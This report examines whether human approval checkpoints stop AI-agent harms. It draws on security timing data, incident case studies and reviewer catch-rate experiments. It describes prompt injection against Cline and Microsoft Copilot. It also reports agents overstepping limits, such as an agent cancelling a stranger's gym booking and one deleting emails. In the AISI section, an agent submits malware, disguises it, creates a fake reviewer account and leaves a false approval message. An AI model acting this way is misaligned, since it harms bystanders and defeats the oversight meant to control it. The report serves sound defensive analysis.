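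In 2025, criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first system they accessed to another, an interval the security company CrowdStrike (2026) calls breakout time. They moved 65% faster than in 2024, and the fastest took 27 seconds. If an analyst needs an hour to approve disconnecting a computer, an intruder moving at the average speed will have reached another system before the approval.

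Criminals have also sped up the trade in access, in which one group breaks in and another does the damage. Kutscher reports that the median hand-off time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

Attackers now run their own AI agents. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an intrusion at an Argentine healthcare organisation in which the network's defences blocked an agent's first attempt. The agent changed tactics 29 seconds later. After another 17 minutes, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack) from the server that controls the network's accounts.

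Some intrusions are slower. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a case from the research group Unit 42 in which agents helped an intruder do weeks of work in under ten hours. Most of these figures come from companies that sell faster defences, and they chose which individual cases to publish. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches, and blamed most intrusions on ordinary human and organisational failures.

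Attackers are also exploiting software flaws sooner. The average time from the release of a patch to the first attack was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means attacks began before the patch was released, so approving patches faster could not have stopped the first of them.

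Approving a patch faster can still stop attacks that come after its release. When criminals and spies exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software in 2025, at least two groups attacked before the patches came out and three more afterwards. *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds* (Blake, 2026) reports that Microsoft now puts the median time from discovering a flaw to having a usable attack at under a day.

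Formal approval can take far longer than that. Saxton (2026), in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, contrasts the three hours in his title with the weeks that a new detection rule needs to go live in government. A change board, a committee that approves changes to live systems, must first approve the rule. Such boards are useful because a faulty change can take down a public service even without an attacker. But a detection rule that only raises alerts can hardly do that much harm, and until the board approves it, intruders can operate without setting off those alerts.

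### Automated containment and its errors

Software that disconnects a computer or stops a program without human approval has existed for years. According to SecurityWeek, most security professionals have been wary of it and set it to "alert only", so that a person still decides. Their caution has some basis, as Chad Cragle of the security company Deepwatch says in SecurityWeek that AI tools misclassify threats and overreact to harmless events. He gives no error rates, and public figures on how often automated containment isolates the wrong machine seem to be scarce.

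A company can still work out how likely an alert must be to be real before automatic isolation pays. Let q be the probability that the alert is real, L the extra loss from waiting for a person, and C the cost of isolating a healthy machine. If isolation works, acting at once is cheaper on average when qL is greater than (1 − q)C, which means when

q > C / (C + L)

Suppose waiting would cost €50,000 if an alert is real. Isolating a healthy laptop costs €100 in lost work, so the company should isolate a laptop whenever the alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. Isolating a healthy payments server on payday costs €200,000, which raises the threshold to 80%. The same alert can therefore justify isolating a laptop automatically but phoning someone first if it concerns the server.

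However, people lose patience as false alarms accumulate. If every alert were just above the low threshold of 0.2%, about 500 employees would lose their laptops for each intruder stopped, and the company would probably switch the tool off within a month. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats each false alarm as a separate, small harm.

Automated defence also gives attackers a new target. Someone who learns what triggers isolation can trigger it on purpose, for example to make a shop's own security software disconnect its tills. If the defence is an AI agent, it also reads logs and emails that the attacker partly wrote. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace, quoted in SecurityWeek, lists prompt injection among the weaknesses of such agents. A hijacked defensive agent is another confused deputy that can shut down parts of the network.

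### Which defensive actions can come before approval

A false alarm does much less harm when the company can undo the action it triggers. Suspending an account, disconnecting a laptop, holding a payment or blocking an internet address can stop an attack at once, and someone can reverse a mistake within minutes. A person can review these actions after they take effect. The company can also set them to expire after, say, an hour unless someone confirms them, which limits the harm from a false alarm that nobody reviews.

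Wiping a server, deleting a mailbox or destroying an encryption key should wait for a person's approval even during an attack, because a mistake may be permanent and the action can destroy evidence of what the intruder did. The wait is less risky if a reversible step comes first. Once software has disconnected a server, for example, the intruder can no longer use it, and an engineer can take the afternoon to decide whether to wipe it.

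The same order works for software flaws, with a quick mitigation first and a permanent patch later. Stevens (2026), in *AI-accelerated attacks demand mitigation now, patching later*, reports that Amazon's cloud business and the security company Miggo recommend this. Engineers might temporarily block the kind of request an attack uses, or switch off the vulnerable feature. They can quickly undo the mitigation if it breaks something, and test the patch while the mitigation is in place. Both companies sell security products, but the advice is also useful to companies that don't buy from them.

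Whether an action can be reversed depends on the circumstances as well as the action. Restoring a server requires a working backup, and Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now attack backup systems so that victims cannot recover. Reversing an action also may not undo its side effects. A technician can reconnect a hospital's medication system in five minutes, but a patient who missed a dose while it was offline may already have been harmed.

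## What do real incidents show about missing checkpoints?

In the best-documented incidents so far, usually nobody was in a position to stop the AI agent. But tighter limits on what the agent could do would often have been a better remedy than an approval prompt. To judge each case, it helps to ask which checkpoint was present or missing, whether a person there would have noticed anything wrong, and whether another measure would have stopped the harm more reliably.

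### Cline: an agent that read every bug report

Cline is a coding agent with more than five million installations. Its code is public on GitHub, where anyone can report a bug. On December 21, 2025, its developers added a second agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort new bug reports. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start this agent by opening a report, and the agent could run shell commands while processing it. No developer read the report first or approved the commands.

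The agent could read the code but not change it, and it had no access to the tokens (a kind of password) that Cline used to publish new versions. But it shared temporary storage with an automated job that had those tokens and published a test version every night. Anyone who controlled the agent could therefore tamper with files that the nightly job would later use. The nightly job's tokens could also publish the versions that ordinary users install.

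Security researcher Adnan Khan described this route in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). He reported it privately to Cline on January 1, 2026, tried several more times to reach someone, and published his findings on February 9. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens, including one for npm, the public library from which programmers install JavaScript software. Someone deleted the wrong npm token, but the dashboard Cline used to check the work showed no active ones. On February 17, an unknown person used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

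That version stayed up for about eight hours. Its only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. The public security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low, and Cline found no unauthorised releases of its more widely used editor extension. Before February 9, the extension's tokens were also exposed, and the danger was much greater. Snyk, a security company that works with Cline, points out in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that a malicious extension would have reached every developer with automatic updates.

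Accounts of the case often merge what Khan demonstrated with what the intruder did.

| Step | What Khan showed | What is known about the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a bug report makes the agent run an outsider's code | It worked in every attempt on his own copy of the project | Unconfirmed; Khan calls it the most obvious way in |
| The outsider's code tampers with the nightly job's files | He explained how, but did not try it on Cline's project | Nightly jobs that failed between January 31 and February 3 bear traces of tampering |
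| The outsider takes the tokens from the nightly job | He explained how, but did not try it | On February 10, an anonymous emailer told Khan they had working tokens |
| The outsider publishes an unauthorised version | He did not try it | Cline confirms that this happened on February 17 |

Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a blog post that dates the intruder's bug report to January 28, three days before the first failed job. The timing is consistent with the attack starting from that report, but neither Cline nor Khan mentions it. The attack most likely began with prompt injection, though the public evidence does not prove this.

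Cline did have a human checkpoint. It told Khan that a maintainer (a developer responsible for the project) had to approve production releases. But this approval step was part of Cline's own release process, and anyone with the npm token could publish outside it.

In Khan's test, the sorting agent proposed to install a helper program that seemed to come from Cline's own project. If a maintainer had instead needed to approve each of the agent's commands, an attentive one might have asked why sorting a bug report required new software. A hurried maintainer would probably have clicked "approve", because the request looked routine and the approval prompt would not have shown the harmful part inside the program.

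Taking away the agent's ability to run commands would have been surer, and the agent hardly needed it to sort bug reports. Cline's repairs mostly follow this reasoning:

- It removed the sorting agent, and will limit any future one to reading, with no shell access.
- Jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer use the shared storage.
- Releases on npm no longer depend on long-lived tokens, and each one carries cryptographic proof of the source code and job that produced it.
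- Staff who replace a token must now test that the old one has stopped working, instead of relying on a dashboard.

None of these repairs requires a person to approve an agent's commands, although removing the agent made that unnecessary. Cline is still working on a formal process, with deadlines, for handling vulnerability reports, which may matter as much as the technical changes. The first traces of tampering date from January 31, so acting on Khan's report within four weeks would probably have closed the route before the intruder used it.

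### EchoLeak: a leak with nothing to approve

EchoLeak, mentioned earlier, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that draws on a user's emails and files to answer questions. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger's email could make Copilot send some of that material out of the organisation without any action by the victim. The attack involved no shell commands or publishing tokens. There is no public sign that anyone used the flaw against a customer before Microsoft fixed it.

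No one had to approve the web request that carried the confidential data out, and it is hard to see where a useful checkpoint could have gone. Copilot reads email and files all day, so a prompt before each reading would make it useless. A prompt before each outgoing web request would have come at the right moment, but the user would have seen a long web address in which the confidential part looked much like the rest. Few people could tell such an address from the many harmless ones that web pages load automatically.

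A rule in ordinary code that stops the assistant from contacting unapproved addresses doesn't depend on anyone recognising the data. An attacker can still get around it by finding an approved address that passes data on, but that requires a second flaw, while human review can fail because a tired reviewer approves a single request by mistake.

### The gym booking: a victim the prompt would not name

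In August 2026, Australian media reported a case in which an AI agent helped its user but harmed a stranger. A man in Melbourne had asked the agent to book a pilates class that often filled up. Tidy (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, dates the events to April and says the man used WhatsApp to instruct the agent, which ran on OpenClaw. The agent found a way to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also cancelled the place of the person at the top of a waiting list, which moved its user from fourth to third.

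The user told the agent to reverse the cancellation, but it could not. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the booking software checked which account a request came from before making a reservation or adding someone to a waiting list, but not before cancelling. The agent could therefore remove the stranger from the waitlist but not put them back, and apparently nobody told the stranger.

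Accounts disagree about the order of events. Tidy and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) both put the cancellation after the user asked whether the agent could move him up the list. According to The Next Web, the agent made the cancellation as a test before he asked. If so, it harmed a stranger without any request that could explain it, rather than taking a dubious request too far. The story rests largely on the user's own account. He has deleted his blog post about it, and Information Age reports public scepticism because he works for a company that sells AI products.

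A day after the first report, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) noted that the user had not explicitly approved the cancellation. It advised people to keep a human in the loop, particularly where other users may be affected. That is sensible, but an ordinary approval prompt would probably not have shown that the cancellation would harm someone else. The prompt would have displayed a request to cancel a booking, with the customer's identifier, which in this system was a 36-character string. The agent had just made bookings for months ahead, so the user could easily have assumed the booking was his own.

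A better prompt would state that the booking belongs to someone else. The agent apparently had this information, since it later told its user which place on the list it had cancelled. But even a fully informed user isn't a neutral reviewer when he gains a place by approving the cancellation. The clerk who checks an invoice protects their employer, but nobody in this workflow represented the person at the top of the list.

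The agent did stop for approval once, before emailing the booking company about the flaw. It drafted the email at the user's request and sent it only after he replied "Yeah, send it." So the workflow had a human checkpoint before a low-risk email but not before an irreversible cancellation.

The surest remedy was for the gym's software to check who owned a booking before cancelling it. That would stop any agent, or any spiteful member who found the same gap. The user could not add this check, but he could limit the agent to the options that the gym's website offers an ordinary customer. One technology journalist quoted by The Next Web now ends every request to an agent with an instruction to stay within such limits. The instruction may well help, but no software enforces it.

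### The mailbox: a checkpoint that existed only in words

ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher’s Emails* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI security at Meta, asked OpenClaw to go through her overflowing inbox and suggest what to delete or archive. It began deleting the emails instead.

Yue had asked for a human checkpoint by telling the agent to suggest deletions, since a person has to approve a suggestion before it is carried out. But nothing outside the model made the agent wait for her approval. If the agent had shown her the list of deletions, she would have noticed at once that it was wrong. Blocking the agent from deleting messages in her email account would have ensured that it could only make suggestions.

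Of the well-documented cases from 2026, an agent clearing a mailbox is about the closest to routine office work. Companies do not seem to have published comparable accounts of an agent paying a false invoice or granting a false refund.

### The AI Security Institute: a checkpoint on the victim's side

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise from July 2026 in which agents tried to break into simulated networks. The institute ran it 122 times with seven models, under conditions that differ from ordinary use:

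- The agents had open internet access, which AISI had granted deliberately.
- AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, in order to measure the most that the models could do.
- No system built for the purpose watched the runs live.
- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive real people.
- In some runs, a mistake in the task description made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits.

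Agents took 19 actions across ten runs that went beyond the exercise. Nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (21%) accounted for 17 of these actions, and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. These rates are weak evidence about everyday use. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used.

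One Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions. It wrongly connected a real open-source project with its target and submitted a change containing malicious code to the project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas with no role in the exercise, noticed the malware and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the code to look harmless and argued with him. It also created a second account to pose as an independent user who had reviewed the change and found nothing wrong.

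Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent, and began to doubt his own judgement. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help analyse it, and concluded he had been right. The maintainer closed the request without accepting the change.

The agents worked with no human in the loop. The checkpoint that held was the target project's own requirement that a maintainer accept outside code before it takes effect. AISI credits human review but says the margin was narrow in several cases. Demir warned the maintainer before the decision, so the outcome doesn't show that the maintainer would have caught the malware alone. Projects can't rely on a stranger having the time and skill to test a suspicious change.

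The agent aimed several of its tactics at the review itself. It used a second account to imitate separation of duties, playing both the author and the independent reviewer. According to the extracts from AISI's technical report that Willison published, it also left the next AI agent a fake automated message that the change already had approval. Software that looks up the recorded decision, as *Guarded Commits* proposes, would ignore such a message, but a person or an agent skimming the discussion might believe it. Reviewing also carried risk, because the agent briefly gained access to Demir's isolated environment while he was testing the code.

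A person at AISI would probably have recognised these actions as wrong, and would have had good reason to refuse to approve an account under an invented name or an email to a stranger with a file attached. But approving every step would have meant reading each command in 122 long runs, most of which went as planned. AISI is instead restricting which parts of the internet its agents can reach and adding live monitoring that can block an action. It had already restricted internet access in all its other tests.

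Network limits would have been the surest protection, because an agent that can't reach GitHub can't deceive anyone there. Monitoring would mainly have saved time, since the unsanctioned actions began on July 25 and AISI didn't notice unusual traffic until the morning of July 28. Shutting down all the runs then took about an hour.

Experts disagree about how surprising the behaviour was. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the disabled filters. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that a system asked to hack will hack, and worries that people who talk of rogue AI will overlook the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, puts more emphasis on the agents repeatedly choosing routes that nobody had authorised. He doubts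 that developers know how to train agents not to do this.

The dispute has limited bearing on checkpoint design. Hobbhahn considers AISI's experiment reasonable but says live monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, agrees about the monitoring. The centre's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, goes further in Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, warning that detection after the fact will not be enough.

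### Why published incidents are a biased sample

Counting cases like these is a poor way to judge human checkpoints, because companies rarely publish an attack that a reviewer stopped. When a clerk's phone call exposes a forged invoice, the company has no customers to notify and little reason to tell anyone. The AISI case is an exception because open-source projects review changes in public and the institute chose to disclose what its agents had done.

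Public databases also often miss attempted attacks that a person stopped. *Incident 1680* (2026), the AI Incident Database's entry on Cline, draws on five published reports and statements. The database's notes imply that a new incident normally needs a report from another source before it can have an entry, and an attempt that a clerk stopped would rarely have one.

If only successful attacks become public, incident records can make human checkpoints look harmful when they actually help. Suppose 100 attacks reach companies with a checkpoint and reviewers stop 90 of them, while five attacks reach companies without one and all five succeed. The public record would contain ten failures with a checkpoint and five without, although checkpoints cut the success rate from 100% to 10%.

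The bias can also run the other way. If a manager approves a fraudulent payment without reading it, the payment may look ordinary for months, and the manager has no wish to publicize the mistake. A company may prefer to blame an AI agent rather than the reviewer who was supposed to be watching it. Publicity distorts the sample further. Andrew Kay of the security company Illumio told Information Age that the AI companies' recent disclosures were responsible but also served as "highly effective hype marketing".

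Case studies can still show how an attack got past a checkpoint, such as through the surviving token at Cline. They can't give a catch rate, which requires counting every dangerous action a reviewer saw, including those the reviewer stopped. Researchers can get that count by planting the dangerous actions themselves.

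## How often do human reviewers catch a dangerous action?

In one controlled experiment, people refused about one in seven plainly dangerous commands. In other tests, rates ranged from under 10% to almost 90%, largely because the tests gave people different warnings and defined a catch differently.

### One planted command per person

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment set up for the study and answered approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

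Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic also tested auto mode, its automated reviewer, on the same commands, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The announcement gives the totals and the counts for the two cells where the person and auto mode disagreed. The other counts can be calculated by subtraction.

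| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The six commands in the top row are the ones that auto mode allowed but testers refused. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so people apparently tended to miss the commands that auto mode missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If their errors had been independent, it would have risen to 90.5%. Both gains are small because testers caught so few of the commands.

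Fatigue explains only part of the low catch rate, because even early in a session about five testers in six approved the dangerous command. Repetition seems to have lowered the catch rate further, but some of the fall from 17% to 5% may have other causes. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

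### Reasons to doubt the 13.6%

Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also gives no false-positive rate for either reviewer in this test. A catch rate alone is weak evidence of judgement, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches 100% of dangerous commands.

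As a rough comparison, real Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. If the testers also refused about 3% of harmless commands, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a harmless one, which shows some discernment. A catch rate of 5% after 50 prompts would be hardly better than refusing at random.

The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. Deleting every file on a disposable test machine does little harm, and someone paid to finish a coding task might reasonably approve it. A programmer whose own laptop holds three years of work would probably check more carefully. But other features of the test should have made the command easier to catch. People usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the command was clearly dangerous. A hijacked agent could also have offered a plausible reason for it. It isn't clear how these differences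 affect the result overall.

Harmful actions get past real users even though they have something to lose. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The analysis doesn't count the harmful actions that users refused, so it can't show what share they caught.

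Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show whether a few people are reliably careful or everyone is careful occasionally. The difference matters if an attacker tries the same reviewer twice. If every reviewer has a 13.6% chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching both is under 2%, but it is 13.6% if that share of reviewers catch everything and the rest catch nothing. In the second case, employers could look for the careful reviewers and give them the sensitive approvals.

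### Noticing an attack without stopping it

Li and colleagues tested whether people notice when their AI agent has been compromised. They recruited 303 participants online and gave each three tasks from a set of nine, with an agent that the researchers had compromised. One agent ranked job candidates after reading a CV with hidden instructions. Another recommended a malicious software package. An email agent collected personal details from the inbox, sent them to the attacker and deleted the evidence.

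The participants had no dangerous command to approve or refuse. After the tasks, the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Anyone who answered "yes" or "unsure" counted as having perceived the risk. To count as identifying the attack, participants also had to describe correctly how it worked. By these measures, 8.6% of participants perceived the risk and 2.7% identified the attack.

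Neither figure is a catch rate. A clerk who rejects an invoice because the logo looks wrong has stopped the attack, even without identifying it. A participant who found the agent's answer odd but used it anyway perceived the attack and didn't stop it. Every task contained an attack, so the study didn't measure how often people report something unusual when nothing is wrong. The attacks also left different amounts of evidence. The email agent erased its traces, while another agent spelled "University" as "Universität" in a cover letter, which someone might notice and reasonably ignore.

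The 8.6% figure covers only participants who saw a single disclaimer at the start. The rate of noticing an attack rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work. The overall rate was 14.1%. The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so a real product could copy it only if its software could already detect the attack.

The paper has inconsistencies that weaken these comparisons. Its methods section describes three groups of about 100 people, but its results use groups of 183, 60 and 60. It also presents 2.7% as the identification rate in one place and as a perception rate in another. The finding that most people noticed nothing probably still holds, but the exact benefit of each warning is less certain.

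Technical experts did no better than other participants, and in some tasks did worse. None of the IT professionals noticed the malicious package, compared with 8.1% of general users. When assessing a job candidate's code, 9.1% of professionals and 13.5% of general users noticed the attack. Li and colleagues suggest that experts checked the quality of the agent's output but trusted the process that produced it.

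That is plausible, but the paper reports no significance test for the difference. Among participants who saw only the disclaimer, the overall rates were 6.8% for 69 professionals and 9.6% for 114 general users, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. It is safer to conclude that technical expertise didn't protect people than that it harmed them. Confidence didn't protect them either, since people who were sure they could spot problems with AI perceived 8.0% of the attacks, compared with 8.9% for the less confident.

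### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

An agent that shops or books on someone's behalf can encounter a dark pattern, a design that manipulates visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A pre-ticked box that shares personal data is one example. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a supervisor helps. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on eight others. They supervised by watching recordings, and letting the video run counted as approval while skipping ahead counted as disagreement.

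Tang and colleagues write that supervision improved avoidance of dark patterns in 14 of the 16 tasks. By their percentages, however, avoidance improved in ten tasks, was 100% with and without supervision in four, and declined in two. About eleven people faced each dark pattern in each condition, so one person's choice changes a percentage by roughly nine points.

The agent deserves much of the credit for the good results. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided eleven of the dark patterns and paused to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs avoided the first eleven at least 90% of the time. The five on which Operator had paused say more about human judgement:

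| Dark pattern | People working alone who avoided it | Supervisors who avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded consent question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Account registration that only seemed compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Supervisors averaged 54% on these five, well above the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment. These were not attacks on the agent, and the samples are tiny, but the way people supervised may help explain the gap. They mostly let the agent run, and almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to, such as before placing an order. Occasional requests are easier to take seriously than frequent ones.

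Some supervisors avoided a trap without recognising it by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This caution is useful in security, where a reviewer can refuse a payment before working out what is wrong with it.

People also noticed less when they supervised an agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling: people follow the agent's path and lose sight of the rest of the page. One participant said the agent had picked a product and "I did not even see other ones." A manager reviewing the one order an agent has matched to an invoice may likewise never look at the orders it passed over.

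### Checking the work and missing the fault

Reviewers can miss faults even when they pay attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found that people often check an agent's work but check the wrong thing. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, run it, edit it or question the agent before handing it over. In two of each person's tasks, the code had a silent defect, a fault that the study's automatic checks did not reveal. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

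Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

One task was to calculate a customer's bill, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

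In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the compulsory check, though in 23 of these the extra effort was generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. Participants produced evidence that exposed the fault in 35 cases, recognised what it meant in 30 and fixed the fault in 26. They fixed another two by other routes. Participants usually understood the evidence once they had it, but in about half of the cases they never produced it, and even careful checks can miss a fault that they don't test for.

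The faults were ordinary bugs, and success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The 39% average therefore depends heavily on which bugs the researchers chose.

### Habituation and approval fatigue

Psychologists and engineers were studying these failures long before AI agents existed. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier research on computer security warnings found that people pay less attention to warnings that keep appearing, an effect called habituation, and that displaying a permission request doesn't ensure that users understand it.

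Approval fatigue is much the same problem in a new setting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard it as a core vulnerability.

People may also respond to fatigue by turning off the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had permission to act without asking, and some of those users had chosen this to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Prompts that didn't explain what the command would do played a part in 31, and paying more attention to those prompts wouldn't help much.

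### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a related difficulty. When a machine takes over routine work, the people who now supervise it get less of the practice they need to step in when it fails. Later research reviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues found that people monitor a reliable system less and may accept its recommendations instead of looking for evidence themselves.

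Checking a reliable system less often is partly sensible. A reviewer who has checked an agent's work 200 times without finding an error has good reason to expect none the next time. But that record is little evidence of how the agent will behave under attack, because it may handle ordinary invoices reliably and still follow instructions hidden in a forged one. Mitchell and colleagues add that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and situations that demand deep familiarity, which is where their oversight matters most.

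An agent's influence on a reviewer can be hard to see. In Anthropic's experiment, 50 analysts followed the agent's randomly assigned preference 86% of the time. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that participants later recalled most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet when they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. All the options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake in itself, but an auditor who read those justifications would have found little sign of the agent's influence. Companies sometimes require a written reason for each approval as proof of independent judgement, but these reasons may be weaker evidence than they seem.

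### Rare dangers are easier to miss

People who search for something rare, such as a weapon in an airport X-ray or a tumour in a screening scan, tend to miss it more often than they would if it were common, partly because they adjust to what they usually find.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous commands and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless ones. If one command in three is dangerous, 300 prompts lead to 90 correct refusals and ten mistaken ones. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, 1,000 prompts lead to about one correct refusal and 50 mistaken ones. The reviewer's judgement is equally good in both cases, but in the second case nearly all refusals are mistakes. Each mistake delays the work and may annoy a colleague, so the reviewer learns to refuse less often.

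Acting on that lesson can be expensive. If a mistaken refusal costs €1 of someone's time and an approved dangerous command costs €10,000, refusing saves money on average whenever the chance of danger is above 0.01%. About 2% of this reviewer's refusals are correct, so refusing is well worth it, even though it usually seems unnecessary day to day.

A browser game gives a hint of how well people catch dangerous commands when danger is common and they know to look for it. Players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock, and about 34% of the commands are threats. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, the game's creator analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. The average player missed about a third of the threats but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes an entire disk. By comparison,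 people in Anthropic's experiment missed 86.4% of the clearly dangerous commands.

The gap can't be attributed to rarity alone, because the game warned its players, many of whom presumably played because the subject interested them, and the two tests used different commands. Still, the result makes it unlikely that most people fail to recognise a destructive command when they are looking for one.

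The players' vigilance also led them to block harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, a routine step that loses nothing of value. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five harmless commands. In a real job, a reviewer who blocked so many harmless commands would soon be removed from the role or frustrate everyone waiting for an answer.

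Players were also much worse at spotting less obvious threats. They missed 35% of attempts to read passwords and similar files outside the agent's task. The command they missed most often, at 64.7%, was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project has stored as "analyze". The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that this script sent data to an outside address. Most players either didn't read the log or didn't understand it. Attackers can exploit this by hiding a harmful action behind a familiar name.

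### When people do better

Several results suggest that human reviewers don't inevitably have a low catch rate. The first three rows below show how many silent defects participants fixed in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. The last row shows how many attacks participants perceived after an interrupting alert in Li and colleagues' study.

| What differed | Lower result | Higher result |
|---|---|---|
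| Programming skill | Beginners: 17% | Advanced programmers: 57% |
| Feedback on earlier work | First round, before feedback: 28% | Second round, after feedback: 51% |
| Time since a visible failure | One correct task in between: 9% | Directly after the failure: 50% |
| Difficulty of checking | Manipulated travel prices: 15% | Sabotaged web search: 50% |

**Skill.** The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the difference between them is uncertain. The difference also seems to conflict with the poor results of the IT professionals in the study by Li and colleagues. This may be because programming skill helps people find faults in code without helping them notice that someone has tampered with the agent's sources. If so, companies should choose reviewers who know the kind of action they are reviewing. An accounts clerk who deals with a supplier every week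 may judge its new bank details better than a security engineer would. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many silent defects people fixed.

**Feedback.** Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. They did about as much extra checking in the second round, but it was more successful. Practice may explain some of the gain. One participant said that failing a task had suggested there "might be a trap", so expecting a test may also have helped. Most people who approve an agent's actions never get such feedback, and they learn that they approved the wrong thing only if something visibly breaks.

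Participants seemed to pay closer attention after a visible failure, but only briefly. The 9% comes from one success in 11 tasks by six people, and the researchers consider the pattern suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% afterwards. A company probably can't rely on last month's incident to keep its reviewers alert.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The longer time presumably includes fixing the defect, so the gap overstates how much extra time helps people find one. But a reviewer with ten seconds per prompt doesn't have time to run the kind of test that exposed the billing error.

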